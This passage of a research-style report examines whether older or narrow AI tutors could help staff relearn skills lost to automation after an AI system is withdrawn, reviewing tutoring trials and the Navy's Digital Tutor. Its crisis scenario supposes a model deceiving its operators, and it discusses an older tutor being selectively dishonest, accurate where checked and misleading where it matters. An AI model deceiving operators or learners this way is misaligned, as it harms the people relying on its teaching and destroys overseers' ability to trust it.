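# Using older or trusted AI systems as tutors to help people relearn skills after an AI crisis

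## The proposal and the steps of its argument

When an organisation hands a task to an AI system, the people who used to do the task get less practice, and some lose the skill. This matters little while the system runs, but it can cause serious problems if the organisation has to switch the system off, because the work then returns to people who no longer do it well. One proposal is to have AI systems that people still trust, such as older language models or narrow tutoring programs, teach the lost skills, with offline manuals as the fallback.

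Suppose a hospital uses a recent AI system to plan radiotherapy. Its dosimetrists, who work out how to deliver the prescribed radiation dose, used to build each plan by hand and now mostly check what the system proposes. Then investigators discover that a closely related model has been deceiving its operators, and the hospital withdraws its own system while patients still need plans. This crisis is invented, but staff already report losing skill. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of radiotherapy staff who use an AI planning tool, one participant said she had "gotten slower without it", and several others said much the same. When a colleague argued for regular manual practice, another replied that it would be hard to win support for this while the tool made everyone 15% faster.

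Both parts of the hospital's problem have happened, though separately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the AI company received a government order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and had to disable its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. The government issued the order on national security grounds, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, so nobody had accused the models themselves of bad faith. The episode is good evidence that models can be withdrawn within hours while older ones stay available, but weaker evidence about a crisis of trust, which might extend to older models.

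The part of the argument about skills draws on an accounting case. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a company that stopped using software that had automated one of its accounting processes. They found that the damage to the accountants' skills was hard to see while the software ran. They also found that stopping it disrupted both daily work and wider processes, and that the staff and the company then used various coping strategies to recover.

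A workable way to relearn would have some value even before a crisis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system and still find stopping it very hard because it has no working alternative. A hospital that expects months of chaos will hesitate to shut its system down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. By that definition, the hospital that cannot plan treatments has lost some control even with the system safely off.

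### Relearning, tutors and how to measure them

Relearning a lost skill is substantially faster than learning it the first time, according to a century of memory research cited by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. Their theory predicts the same for skills that people lose by delegating to AI, but they have not tested this. Psychologists call the share of the original learning time that relearning does not need "savings". Someone who took 100 hours to learn a procedure and 40 to relearn it shows savings of 60%.

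A tutor, whether a person or a program, is meant to prepare the learner to do a task alone. An assistant does the task, or part of it, for the user. The same language model can play either role, depending on its instructions and what the user asks. A tired dosimetrist may well turn a tutor into an assistant by asking for the answer.

For this reason, the measure that counts is a test the learner takes without the AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school mathematics students either an ordinary chatbot or a guided tutor. Practice scores rose by 48% with the chatbot and 127% with the tutor, but the chatbot group later did worse in an exam without AI than students who had never used it.

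For the proposal to work, a tutor must do more than avoid that harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who received feedback on how they were using an AI assistant scored close to the control group, which had no AI, on the unaided test. That is a decent result for an assistant, but a tutor has to leave its learners ahead of people who studied without it, or get them to the same level sooner.

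Researchers usually report such a lead as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose trainees with a tutor average 76 points on an unaided test, trainees without one average 70, and the standard deviation is 15. The effect size is 6/15, or 0.4 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee with a tutor does better than about 66% of those without one.

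The speed-up, k, is the time trainees need to reach a given result without the tutor divided by the time they need with it. If trainees reach the pass mark in 60 hours alone and in 40 hours with a tutor, k is 1.5. An effect size does not measure time saved, so converting between the two requires extra assumptions about how scores rise with study time.

### The candidate teachers

Older models are general-purpose language models whose training finished before the systems involved in the crisis existed. They are attractive as tutors because one model can explain subjects as different as dose planning and depreciation schedules, and can answer questions that no textbook author foresaw. This breadth also makes them hard to vouch for, since nobody has checked their answers on most of the subjects they will discuss.

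A narrow tutoring program teaches one subject or occupation using content that experts wrote or checked, which makes it easier to trust. It is useless outside its subject, and someone must have built one for the relevant occupation before the crisis began.

Offline manuals are the fallback. A manual on paper or a local disk needs no supplier, and nobody can alter a printed one remotely, but it can't correct a reader who misunderstands it. Owning a manual is also only a small part of being prepared. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for how firms should handle dependence on AI, treats a fallback to manual work as fictional once the firm has let the manual process deteriorate. It accepts human oversight as a safeguard only if the people are in post, still competent and get regular practice. The same standard seems fair for an AI tutor that exists only in a contingency plan.

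If an older model is trusted and available, the organisation could let it do the work, as Anthropic's customers could when they lost Fable 5. In many offices that will be the sensible choice, and nobody will need to relearn anything. Teaching makes sense when the older model has good textbook knowledge but is too weak or unreliable to carry out the task, or when the organisation wants people who can do the work because it has just experienced the harm of depending on AI. Teaching may also be safer, because a person who has learned a procedure can practise it on old cases with known answers before handling a live one. A tutor's mistake then passes through at least one check before it hurts anyone, though how useful that check is depends on the learner.

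### Who has to learn

Some staff, like the senior dosimetrists in the example, once had the skill but have lost fluency. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word de-skilling only for this case and says that its remedy, bringing back the practice that the AI displaced, is the simplest in principle. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks than in physical ones, so the dosimetrists' skills may fade fairly quickly. A tutor mostly gives these people exercises and corrections, and they retain enough skill to notice some of its errors.

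Others never had the skill. A dosimetrist who qualified after the hospital bought its system may have checked thousands of plans without ever building one. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) notes that medical educators call this never-skilling, where trainees rely on AI from the beginning and the skill never forms. These people would be learning the skill for the first time, without the head start that earlier learning gives. They would gain most from a good tutor but are also the easiest to mislead.

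The hardest case is an organisation whose last practitioners have left. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human capacity it displaced. He lists a shortage of skilled staff and the loss of tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, among the lasting effects. Manuals lack this knowledge, and an older model probably lacks it too, because it learned from text. The organisation also has nobody left to set or mark the unaided test. It therefore needs outside practitioners at least as much as it needs a tutor.

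Managers may not know which of these situations they are in. *AI as Teammate* calls de-skilling the most visible kind of harm, because assessments that once showed competence begin to show decline. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, found in a case study of automated office work that neither workers nor managers may acknowledge the erosion. The two papers can both be right, because assessments reveal a decline only if staff take them without the AI, and a company that trusts its software has little reason to arrange that. In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but these fears don't measure whether skills have declined.

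### The six premises

The proposal works only if all of the following hold, at least roughly:

1. AI tutors speed learning.
2. The gain carries over to occupational skills and to relearning.
3. The time saved is large enough to matter.
4. The skill remains when the tutor goes.
5. The tutor is accurate and honest.
6. The tutor is available in the crisis.

Some steps in the argument would do much more damage than others if they failed. One step is that AI tutors speed up learning, which depends on what they are compared with. An AI tutor that is slower than a skilled human teacher could still be worth having, because human teachers of a neglected skill will be scarce. But if it is no faster than a manual and practice cases, it adds nothing and the proposal fails.

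If the gain from tutoring does not carry over to new settings, the proposal would become narrower or fail, depending on where the gain stops. A gain found among teenagers learning algebra may not appear among adults learning to plan radiotherapy, which would leave the proposal without a basis. If it does appear among those adults, but only when they learn a skill for the first time, the tutor would still help staff who never had the skill. Experienced staff, who might need little more than a week of practice, would manage without it.

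The case for the proposal is also weaker when tutoring saves little time. With a speed-up of 1.5, a ten-hour refresher takes a little under seven hours, which hardly justifies the risk of bringing in another AI system. A 600-hour course takes 400 hours, and saving 200 hours per person is worth some trouble. How soon people need the skills matters as much as the total hours saved. Margondai and colleagues stress that in aviation or clinical medicine the delay while people relearn is the failure, so a tutor that brings a hospital's staff back in four weeks instead of six helps only if the hospital can get through the first four. In a withdrawal as short as the one in June 2026, most people would barely have started relearning before it ended.

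The proposal fails in its aim if people lose the skill once the tutor is gone, because the organisation would then have replaced its dependence on one AI system with dependence on a weaker one. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* therefore recommends that researchers who evaluate tutors measure whether gains persist after the tutor is removed.

People can manage an inaccurate tutor where someone can check its answers, so inaccuracy would limit the proposal to subjects with answer keys or surviving experts. Deliberate dishonesty is worse because the tutor could be right in every lesson that someone is likely to check and mislead people in the one that matters. Serious suspicion of dishonesty would rule out the older model altogether and leave only the narrow programs and the manuals.

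A crisis may make some copies of the older model unavailable but not others. A hosted model, which runs on its maker's or a cloud company's servers, can disappear along with the model it was meant to stand in for. A copy on the hospital's own machines would survive that, if the hospital had made one. If only paper survives, the AI part of the proposal can't be used in that crisis.

The premises must also all be true of the same teacher and the same skill. The proposal is of little use if the available teachers are older models but people can trust only narrow programs. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be about 26%. This figure is only an illustration, and the premises are surely not independent, because a crisis severe enough to make people doubt older models might also lead companies or governments to switch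 them off.

### A remedy from the same family

An organisation that lost a skill by relying on AI, and has just found that it cannot trust that AI, would again be relying on AI to relearn the skill. The older model may come from the same company as the withdrawn one and share much of its training data and methods, so it may already have had the same fault in a form that nobody noticed.

Defenders of the proposal can answer that distrust should depend on evidence about the particular system. An older model has a longer record of use, is probably less capable of elaborate deception, and as a tutor needs no access to the hospital's equipment or records. The last point is the strongest because it holds whatever the model's motives. But learners still lack the knowledge to judge what they are taught. Organisations could avoid this problem by keeping people in practice while the AI still works,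 which *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) examines as a form of investment, but this helps only those that started in time.

Searches of preprints, the web and the news in October 2026 found no study that tests the whole proposal. Such a study would start with people who had lost an occupational skill through AI use and take the system away. It would then randomly assign them to learn from an older model, a narrow program or a manual, and test them without help some weeks after the lessons ended. Without such a study, the proposal has to be judged on the evidence for each of its premises. Little is documented even about what happens after an AI system is withdrawn in ordinary circumstances. Frimpong notes that press reports explain why Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down women's applications, but that no independently verified account describes how three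 years of its scores affected the recruiters' own judgement.

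## What trials show about AI tutors and learning

Students who can use AI while they study tend to do slightly better on a later unaided test than students who can't. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combined 14 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), which puts the average student with AI ahead of about 58% of those without it. The paper cites a pooled effect of 0.29 SD for structured human tutoring, or about 61% by the same measure. Both effects are larger than the median of 0.10 SD it cites for 747 randomised trials of educational interventions. The averages for AI and human tutoring come from different trials with different learners and tests, so they can be compared only roughly.

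Each pooled trial had to assign at least 50 students at random, compare AI with no AI, and test everyone without AI afterwards. Subjects included mathematics, programming, physics, economics, languages, engineering and medicine. Some trials lasted a single laboratory session and one lasted eight weeks. Individual results ranged from −0.19 SD, for the ordinary chatbot tested by Bastani and colleagues, to 0.86 SD. The confidence interval is for the average across all these trials, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any one tutor.

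Some of the programs were tutors and others were assistants. Where a trial tested both, Contractor and Reyes averaged the results before pooling them. In one such trial, Hou and colleagues gave an AI system to undergraduates who were new to construction engineering. Students who also received a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher than students who had only lecture slides, while students who used the AI without guidance scored only 0.09 SD higher. The pooled figure of 0.19 SD therefore estimates the effect of giving students AI in some form, and a good tutor probably has a larger effect.

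Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that gave all learners the same AI tool and steered some of them towards using it to learn. In four of the six, the steering raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, Bassner and colleagues gave programming students in Munich no AI, unrestricted ChatGPT, or an AI tutor that offered step-by-step support. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the students without AI. A tutor's design therefore usually matters, but a sensible design doesn't guarantee that students will learn more.

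### AI tutors and human tutors compared

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human tutors directly. The study recruited 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, to prepare for the GRE, a standardised test for admission to American graduate schools. Each participant took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor by text chat, with a human tutor by video call, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test with new questions on the same skills. The tutors saw only the first test.

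The group that watched videos improved by 7.8 percentage points, presumably because they had reviewed their mistakes and knew what to expect. People with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 points more than the video group (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and a half and two extra correct answers. People with a human tutor improved by 7.04 points more than the video group. First-test scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the AI tutors' advantage was roughly 0.3 SD. This is above the pooled average, but the test immediately followed a lesson on the same material.

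A trial may find no difference between two kinds of tutor because it was too small to detect one. To test whether AI and human tutors were equivalent, Northcutt and colleagues therefore set a margin of 4.09 points and checked whether their data ruled out a larger gap in either direction. Over both subjects, AI tutors came out 0.58 points behind human tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.18 behind to 1.03 ahead, so they met the test for equivalence. The margin is generous, though, because a tutor could add 4 points less than the 7 that human tutoring adds and still count as equivalent.

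In separate tests, the AI tutors met the standard for equivalence in mathematics but not in verbal reasoning. In verbal reasoning they were 2.19 points behind, and the interval extended to 4.31 points, beyond that subject's margin of 3.89. The comparison also relies on few human tutors, as nine in each subject taught all 140 human sessions. A simpler analysis that grouped sessions by human tutor and ignored starting scores did not establish equivalence in either subject. The evidence that an hour with an AI tutor is better than an hour without tutoring is much stronger than the evidence that it is as good as an hour with an expert.

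In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the online mathematics platform Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When pupils got a question wrong, they received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching. The success rate on the first question of the next topic was 66.2% after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could plausibly be anything from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the trial doesn't show that LearnLM was better than the human tutors, though the evidence that it was better than the hints is more convincing.

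However, human tutors read every message LearnLM wrote before the pupil saw it, and they sent 76.4% of the messages after changing at most a character or two. Of their edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because another probing question would have exasperated the pupil. Without supervision, LearnLM might have taught less well or driven more pupils away.

Having a person check an AI tutor's messages could still suit a hospital where only one or two people remember how to do the work. When the researchers asked the supervising tutors what was most useful about LearnLM, 82.4% chose being able to support several students at once. An expert supervising an AI tutor could perhaps teach more colleagues than she could alone, though the trial didn't measure this.

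### Whether the choice of model matters

An organisation in a crisis would have to use whichever older model it still trusted and could reach, so it matters whether only the strongest models can teach. Northcutt and colleagues tested 13 AI tutors in each of two subjects, with 12 of them tested in both. The table gives the average gain with each of those 12 across the two subjects, adjusted for starting scores. The setting in brackets is how much reasoning the model did before replying.

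| Tutor | Maker | Sessions | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (extra high) | Anthropic | 158 | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (medium) | OpenAI | 162 | 15.7 (13.4 to 17.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | Google | 165 | 15.4 (13.1 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (low) | Google | 177 | 14.3 (11.8 to 16.7) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (medium) | Google | 179 | 14.1 (12.0 to 16.2) |
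| Opus 4.8 (off) | Anthropic | 157 | 13.6 (11.3 to 16.0) |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | OpenAI | 161 | 13.5 (11.1 to 15.9) |
| Gemma 4 31B (high) | Google | 159 | 13.1 (10.7 to 15.5) |
| GPT-5.4 mini (off) | OpenAI | 161 | 13.0 (10.9 to 15.0) |
| Opus 5 (high) | Anthropic | 153 | 12.6 (9.8 to 15.4) |
| Kimi K2.6 (medium) | Moonshot AI | 161 | 12.2 (9.8 to 14.5) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (low) | Google | 168 | 12.1 (9.7 to 14.5) |
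| Human tutors | | 140 | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) |
| No tutoring | | 190 | 7.8 (5.8 to 9.7) |

All 12 AI tutors did better than no tutoring. Opus 4.8, which stayed available during the June 2026 withdrawal, had the highest average, but the ranking means little because a statistical test found no significant differences among the tutors (p = 0.755). The models may still differ, since with about 160 sessions each, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points.

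The result for Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, is probably the most useful for the proposal. People it taught gained 13.1 points, clearly more than those without a tutor. Its computing cost averaged about 7 cents a session, compared with $21.24 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Gemma was also one of six AI tutors that passed a separate test of equivalence with human tutors. However, it passed only narrowly (p = 0.044), and the researchers did not correct for testing 12 tutors separately. The data are still consistent with Gemma being nearly 4 points worse than the human tutors. An organisation could keep a model like this on its own hardware, and it appears to teach this kind of lesson reasonably well.

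The GRE may be unusually easy for a small model. Its mathematics goes no further than a second course in high-school algebra, which many textbooks and websites cover. Radiotherapy planning is more specialised, and a small model has probably learned much less about it, so the gap between weak and strong models could be wider in that field.

It may also be hard to choose a good tutor by inspecting its lessons. In a second study, 51 expert GRE tutors compared the models' lesson plans without knowing which model wrote each one, and tended to prefer those by Anthropic's Opus models. Yet Opus 5 ranked tenth of the twelve models for how much people learned. These differences in learning may be due to chance, but an organisation would still do better to try a tutor on a few people and test what they learn than to judge it by its lessons.

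A model running on modest hardware may reply slowly. In the mathematics sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right learned more. However, reply times were not randomly assigned, and the pattern was not significant in verbal reasoning. Across the 12 tutors, reply time had almost no relation to the average learning gain, so slow replies seem tolerable.

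Three limits apply to all these results. Everyone took the second test straight after the lesson, so the trial can't show what they remembered a month later. Handshake AI, whose recruitment platform supplied the participants, funded the work, although it has released the data and code for others to check. No group spent the hour working through practice problems alone.

### What the learner would have done otherwise

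The missing practice-only group is a serious gap, because the proposal fails if an AI tutor is no better than manuals and practice cases. Three of the trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled come close to this comparison. They gave all participants the same material and gave some of them AI as well.

Fischer and colleagues had 334 university students in Berlin study two excerpts from an economics textbook. Those who could question an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with the textbook alone. Those who could use it only after ten minutes of reading scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues gave 187 dental students a week of training in operative skills with instructional videos, and let some of them use ChatGPT-3.5 as well. The students with ChatGPT scored 0.67 SD higher than the others on a virtual-reality skills test.

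The dental result is encouraging because it involves a practical skill and a model now several generations old. But the gain is surprisingly large for adding a text chatbot to videos of manual work, and it comes from one moderately sized trial, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

AI can also reduce how much learners practice. When Franco and colleagues had 572 students learn some Esperanto in a laboratory session, those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions and learned no more than those who could only browse the web. A tutor that explains everything clearly could leave a trainee less time for exercises that would have taught her more.

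It is harder for an AI tutor to improve on good practice software than on a textbook. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned pupils used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low note that pupils gain about as much from Khan Academy practice without AI. The trial measured the combined effect of the exercises and the tutor, so the tutor may have contributed very little.

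The Eedi trial's result conflicts with the Tennessee trial's. All of the Eedi pupils practised on the same platform, and those who talked to LearnLM after a mistake were 10 percentage points more likely to get the next topic's first question right than those who read a written hint. But a human tutor supervised every LearnLM message, and pupils entered a conversation automatically when they made a mistake, whereas in Tennessee they had to start one. The conflict may therefore have more to do with whether pupils talked to the tutor than with whether talking to it helps.

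In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared a structured AI tutor with a much stronger alternative, Harvard physics classes in which students work on problems and discuss them. That method has a good record of its own, but students learned more with the AI tutor, and in less time. Contractor and Reyes's pool excludes this trial because its comparison group got a special form of teaching, so the pooled average leaves out one of the most favourable results. The time finding is valuable because most of the other trials report only how much people learned. But this tutor was carefully prepared for teaching, so a hospital that opens a chat window with an older model shouldn't expect the same result.

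### Who designs the tool

Teachers may get more out of AI than an outside supplier because they know their course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. They invited instructors to design their own AI tools, gave them technical help, and randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term. To allow for differences between courses, they compared each class's results with earlier years' results. They measured learning with exams that students took without AI.

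Exam scores in the classes with AI rose by 0.32 SD relative to the other classes when the analysis counted each student equally (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), and by 0.26 SD when it counted each class equally (0.02 to 0.51). Both intervals narrowly exclude zero. Some instructors built coaches that answered a question with another question, some built tutors for exam practice, and others built simulated clients or managers for students to interview. The trial was too small to show which of these worked.

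Li and colleagues credit the result to instructors' knowledge of their own classes, and contrast it with earlier trials in which standard tools harmed learning. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the average in Contractor and Reyes's pool is also positive and its interval overlaps theirs. Part of the gain could also come from redesigning the course, since an instructor who spends weeks thinking about where students get stuck may teach better even without the AI. The trial can't separate this effect from the effect of the tool.

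Whichever explanation is right, someone who understood the subject shaped every tool in this trial. A hospital that still has a few senior dosimetrists could have them write the tutor's instructions and choose its practice cases, preferably before any crisis. An organisation whose last practitioners have left would have to let the model design the course itself. The closest evidence for that is StudentBench, where each model planned its own lessons with little guidance. But Northcutt and colleagues gave every model the student's graded test, which test experts had written.

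### Whether learners use the tutor

In the Tennessee schools, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would raise the effect to 0.14 SD, about double the main result but still below the pooled average. The designers had set Khanmigo to coach rather than give answers, and this may have put pupils off, much as LearnLM's persistent questions annoyed pupils on Eedi.

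Li and colleagues interviewed 25 university instructors who had introduced AI tools, and about half said their students also used them unevenly. One said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once".

AI tutors have had better results in trials where a teacher ran the sessions than in the Tennessee trial. In Sierra Leone, some of 48 mathematics classrooms used a Google AI tutor in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the rest continued as before. The classes with the tutor finished 0.26 SD ahead. In Nigeria, pupils who practised English with a chatbot in teacher-guided sessions after school scored 0.24 SD higher than pupils without it, though the extra hours of English may explain some of that. These trials differ from the Tennessee one in many other ways, but they suggest that scheduled sessions and a person in charge help.

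StudentBench avoided the problem by paying people $50 and keeping them for the full hour. Northcutt and colleagues also left out 186 AI sessions in which the learner had hardly used the tutor. Putting 184 of these back barely changed the comparison with human tutors, so the exclusions probably don't distort that result. But because of them, StudentBench shows what a tutor can do for people who use it, while the Tennessee trial shows what happens when using it is optional.

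Workers in an emergency would probably use a tutor more than the Tennessee pupils did. A dosimetrist who must plan treatments by hand next month knows why she is studying, which a 12-year-old in a remedial mathematics session may not. Her professional pride is also at stake, and her employer can pay her to attend.

Urgency could also lead her to use the tutor badly. Contractor and Reyes model a student who cares about both learning and the essay she hands in. The less she values learning relative to the essay, the more likely she is to let the AI write it. With patients waiting, a hospital values the finished plan very highly, so the temptation to use the tutor as an assistant would be strong. One of the university instructors saw use rise as assignment deadlines approached, but those students were also trying to get a task done.

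Telling staff to use the tutor properly may not be enough. Franco and colleagues gave some of their Esperanto students written advice on using ChatGPT to learn. Those students pasted in the questions less often, but their exam scores did not improve. Setting aside time to practise on old cases seems a better safeguard, because staff would have no live work to hand over to the tutor. Even then, staff who have just learned that one AI system was deceiving them may not want lessons from another, and none of these trials recruited people in that position.

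### Experienced adults, relearning and long courses

Contractor and Reyes's pool contains only students, by design, and the median age in StudentBench was 21. Contractor and Reyes cite few studies of workers, and most of these tested assistants that helped with the job rather than tutors. Experienced staff may learn differently from students. They can connect an explanation to cases they remember, but may have less patience for a tutor that starts from the basics.

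None of the trials was designed to study relearning. StudentBench may have included some relearning by accident, because many of its participants must have learned the algebra at school and forgotten part of it. Its results by starting score are weak evidence about people who have kept most of a skill. In mathematics, participants in the two lower groups of starting scores clearly did better with AI tutoring than with no tutoring, but the result for the top group was inconclusive. This fits the view that a tutor helps most when much of the skill is missing, but it doesn't show that high scorers had nothing to gain, because they had less room to improve on the 27-question test.

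The trials also provide little evidence about long courses. The Tennessee and university trials ran for months, but the AI supplemented ordinary lessons or practice software. A gain from one hour of tutoring can't be multiplied by 600, because students may fix their easiest mistakes in the first hour and gain less from later ones. The main evidence on AI that teaches most of a months-long course comes from programs built for a single occupation, such as the US Navy's Digital Tutor.

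## Tutoring programs built for a single occupation

Narrow tutoring programs provide better evidence than the student trials on whether software can teach people to do a job. Researchers with US military funding began building them in the 1960s, long before language models. The most impressive results come from a program that taught US Navy recruits to maintain and repair computer networks.

### How the programs work

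The simplest teaching software follows a script. It shows some text, asks a question, and jumps to another page depending on the answer. Someone has to foresee every answer and write a page for it. *Adapting Learning with Digital Tutoring* (Fletcher, 2018) recounts that developers found this impossible even for second-grade subtraction.

A tutoring program uses three components to work out its responses during the lesson. A model of the subject contains the knowledge and skills to be learned. A model of the learner estimates how much of this the learner has mastered, and the program updates the estimate as she works. Teaching rules use both models to select the next problem and determine when the program should step in.

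In one fault from the Navy's tests, an officer complains that he isn't receiving email because someone has added a setting to the mail server that sends some of its traffic to the wrong address. If a trainee kept reinstalling the mail software, which is working properly, the program would lower its estimate of how well she understands routing. It would then ask her what path a message takes to the officer's computer, and perhaps set a routing problem next.

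SOPHIE, an electronics tutor that its developers described in 1982, could already do something similar. In one published session, a trainee looking for a fault in a simulated power supply decided to replace a transistor. The transistor's voltage was the same as in SOPHIE's simulation of a healthy circuit, so the trainee had no good reason to blame it. SOPHIE interrupted and asked how exactly the transistor was supposed to have failed.

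These programs have a good record overall. Fletcher cites an analysis he co-wrote of 50 of them, in which the average effect was 0.66 SD and individual results ranged from −0.34 to 3.18 SD. That average is more than three times Contractor and Reyes's 0.19 SD, but Contractor and Reyes also included assistants, and the two sets of studies used different comparison groups.

The benefit may depend on what people need to learn. In four cases, researchers tested a program once on concepts and once on basic facts and simple procedures. The average effect was 0.65 SD for concepts and 0.08 SD for the basics. Fletcher thinks simple drill teaches the basics better and more cheaply. Four cases are not many, but senior dosimetrists who still understand dose planning and have only lost speed might do nearly as well with plain practice as with a tutoring program.

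### Building the Digital Tutor

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, paid for the Navy program, known as the Digital Tutor. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) reports that about 2,000 recruits a year trained as information systems technicians. Technicians in the fleet still sent civilian experts on shore about 5,000 problems a year that they couldn't solve. DARPA wanted to turn novices into experts in 16 weeks, the time the Navy already allowed for initial training.

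The developers first watched and interviewed technicians whom colleagues considered expert, and looked for the experiences and problems that had taught those technicians the most. They then recruited people who knew part of the subject very well and were good at teaching one-on-one. Candidates auditioned by tutoring a student for half an hour, and the developers chose 24.

These tutors taught 15 recruits for 16 weeks, almost always one to one, while the developers recorded the sessions. About half the project's funding went to finding the tutors and running this course. Afterwards a subject expert, usually one of the tutors, reviewed the recordings and worked with a software specialist to turn them into lessons and rules. The team tested each segment on learners and revised it until it was effective enough.

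All this took more than three years. The human-taught course started in January 2009, according to an earlier report, *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012). Four weeks of the digital course were ready for testing by April 2010, seven by November 2010, and all 16 by March 2012.

### How recruits learned with it

Recruits typically spent six hours a day with the program. It explained a concept, then set problems on the same software the fleet used and followed each recruit's steps as he worked. It rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint. It asked why something had or hadn't worked, even after a correct answer, and let careless mistakes stand until the recruit found them. Each topic had a fixed slot of about a week, and recruits who mastered it early got harder problems.

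The program still needed Navy instructors. It alerted one when it couldn't handle a conversation, and instructors also ran a two-hour study session each day, which included practice with physical equipment. An expert often joined the last session of the week to answer the hardest questions. The results therefore apply to a program with human support, as do those of the Eedi trial of LearnLM.

### The final assessment

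In March and April 2012, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, tested three groups of 12 people. The first group had just finished the Digital Tutor course, and the second had finished a 35-week course of lectures and laboratory work. The third consisted of fleet technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience, although other accounts of the assessment put the average at 9.1 or 9.2.

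In the main test, teams of three spent two and a half days troubleshooting, with four teams per group. The problems came from about 20,000 requests for help that the fleet had sent ashore, so a technician on duty had already failed to solve each one. Teams could use their own notes and reference discs, but not the tutor. Three senior examiners agreed on a score from 0 to 5 for each attempt and counted 4 or 5 as a solution.

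The table gives the main results from Fletcher and Morrison.

| Measure | Digital Tutor graduates | 35-week course graduates | Fleet technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting problems attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Problems solved | 104 (74%) | 33 (38%) | 52 (52%) |
| Average team score | 132.4 | 49.5 | 70.0 |
| Harmful changes left behind, per attempt | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Unnecessary steps, per attempt | 0.48 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
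| Interview rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| Security exercise, share of points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The Digital Tutor graduates solved twice as many problems as the fleet technicians and about three times as many as the classroom graduates, who had trained for more than twice as long. They were also the only ones to attempt any problems rated "very hard", and they solved three out of five.

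The Digital Tutor graduates also seem to have made fewer harmful changes, which matters because technicians' own mistakes cause about a fifth of the fleet's trouble reports. But each group had only four teams, and a test across all three groups could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference. On a four-hour written test, the Digital Tutor graduates scored more than 3 standard deviations above both other groups. A network-design exercise had only two teams per group, too few to support a conclusion.

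The fleet technicians did best in the security exercise, where teams had to find and fix weaknesses in a system. Their lead over the Digital Tutor graduates could be due to chance, but the loss of the project's security expert is a plausible cause. The Navy recalled the expert soon after the human-taught course began, and the replacements were less expert and taught much of the material in lectures. The recruits on that first course also scored below fleet technicians in security, and the digital version never made up for the missing expert.

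The program was therefore probably only as good as the people it copied. A hospital that wanted a similar program for dose planning would need to record its best dosimetrists while they still worked there and had the skill.

### How far to trust the result

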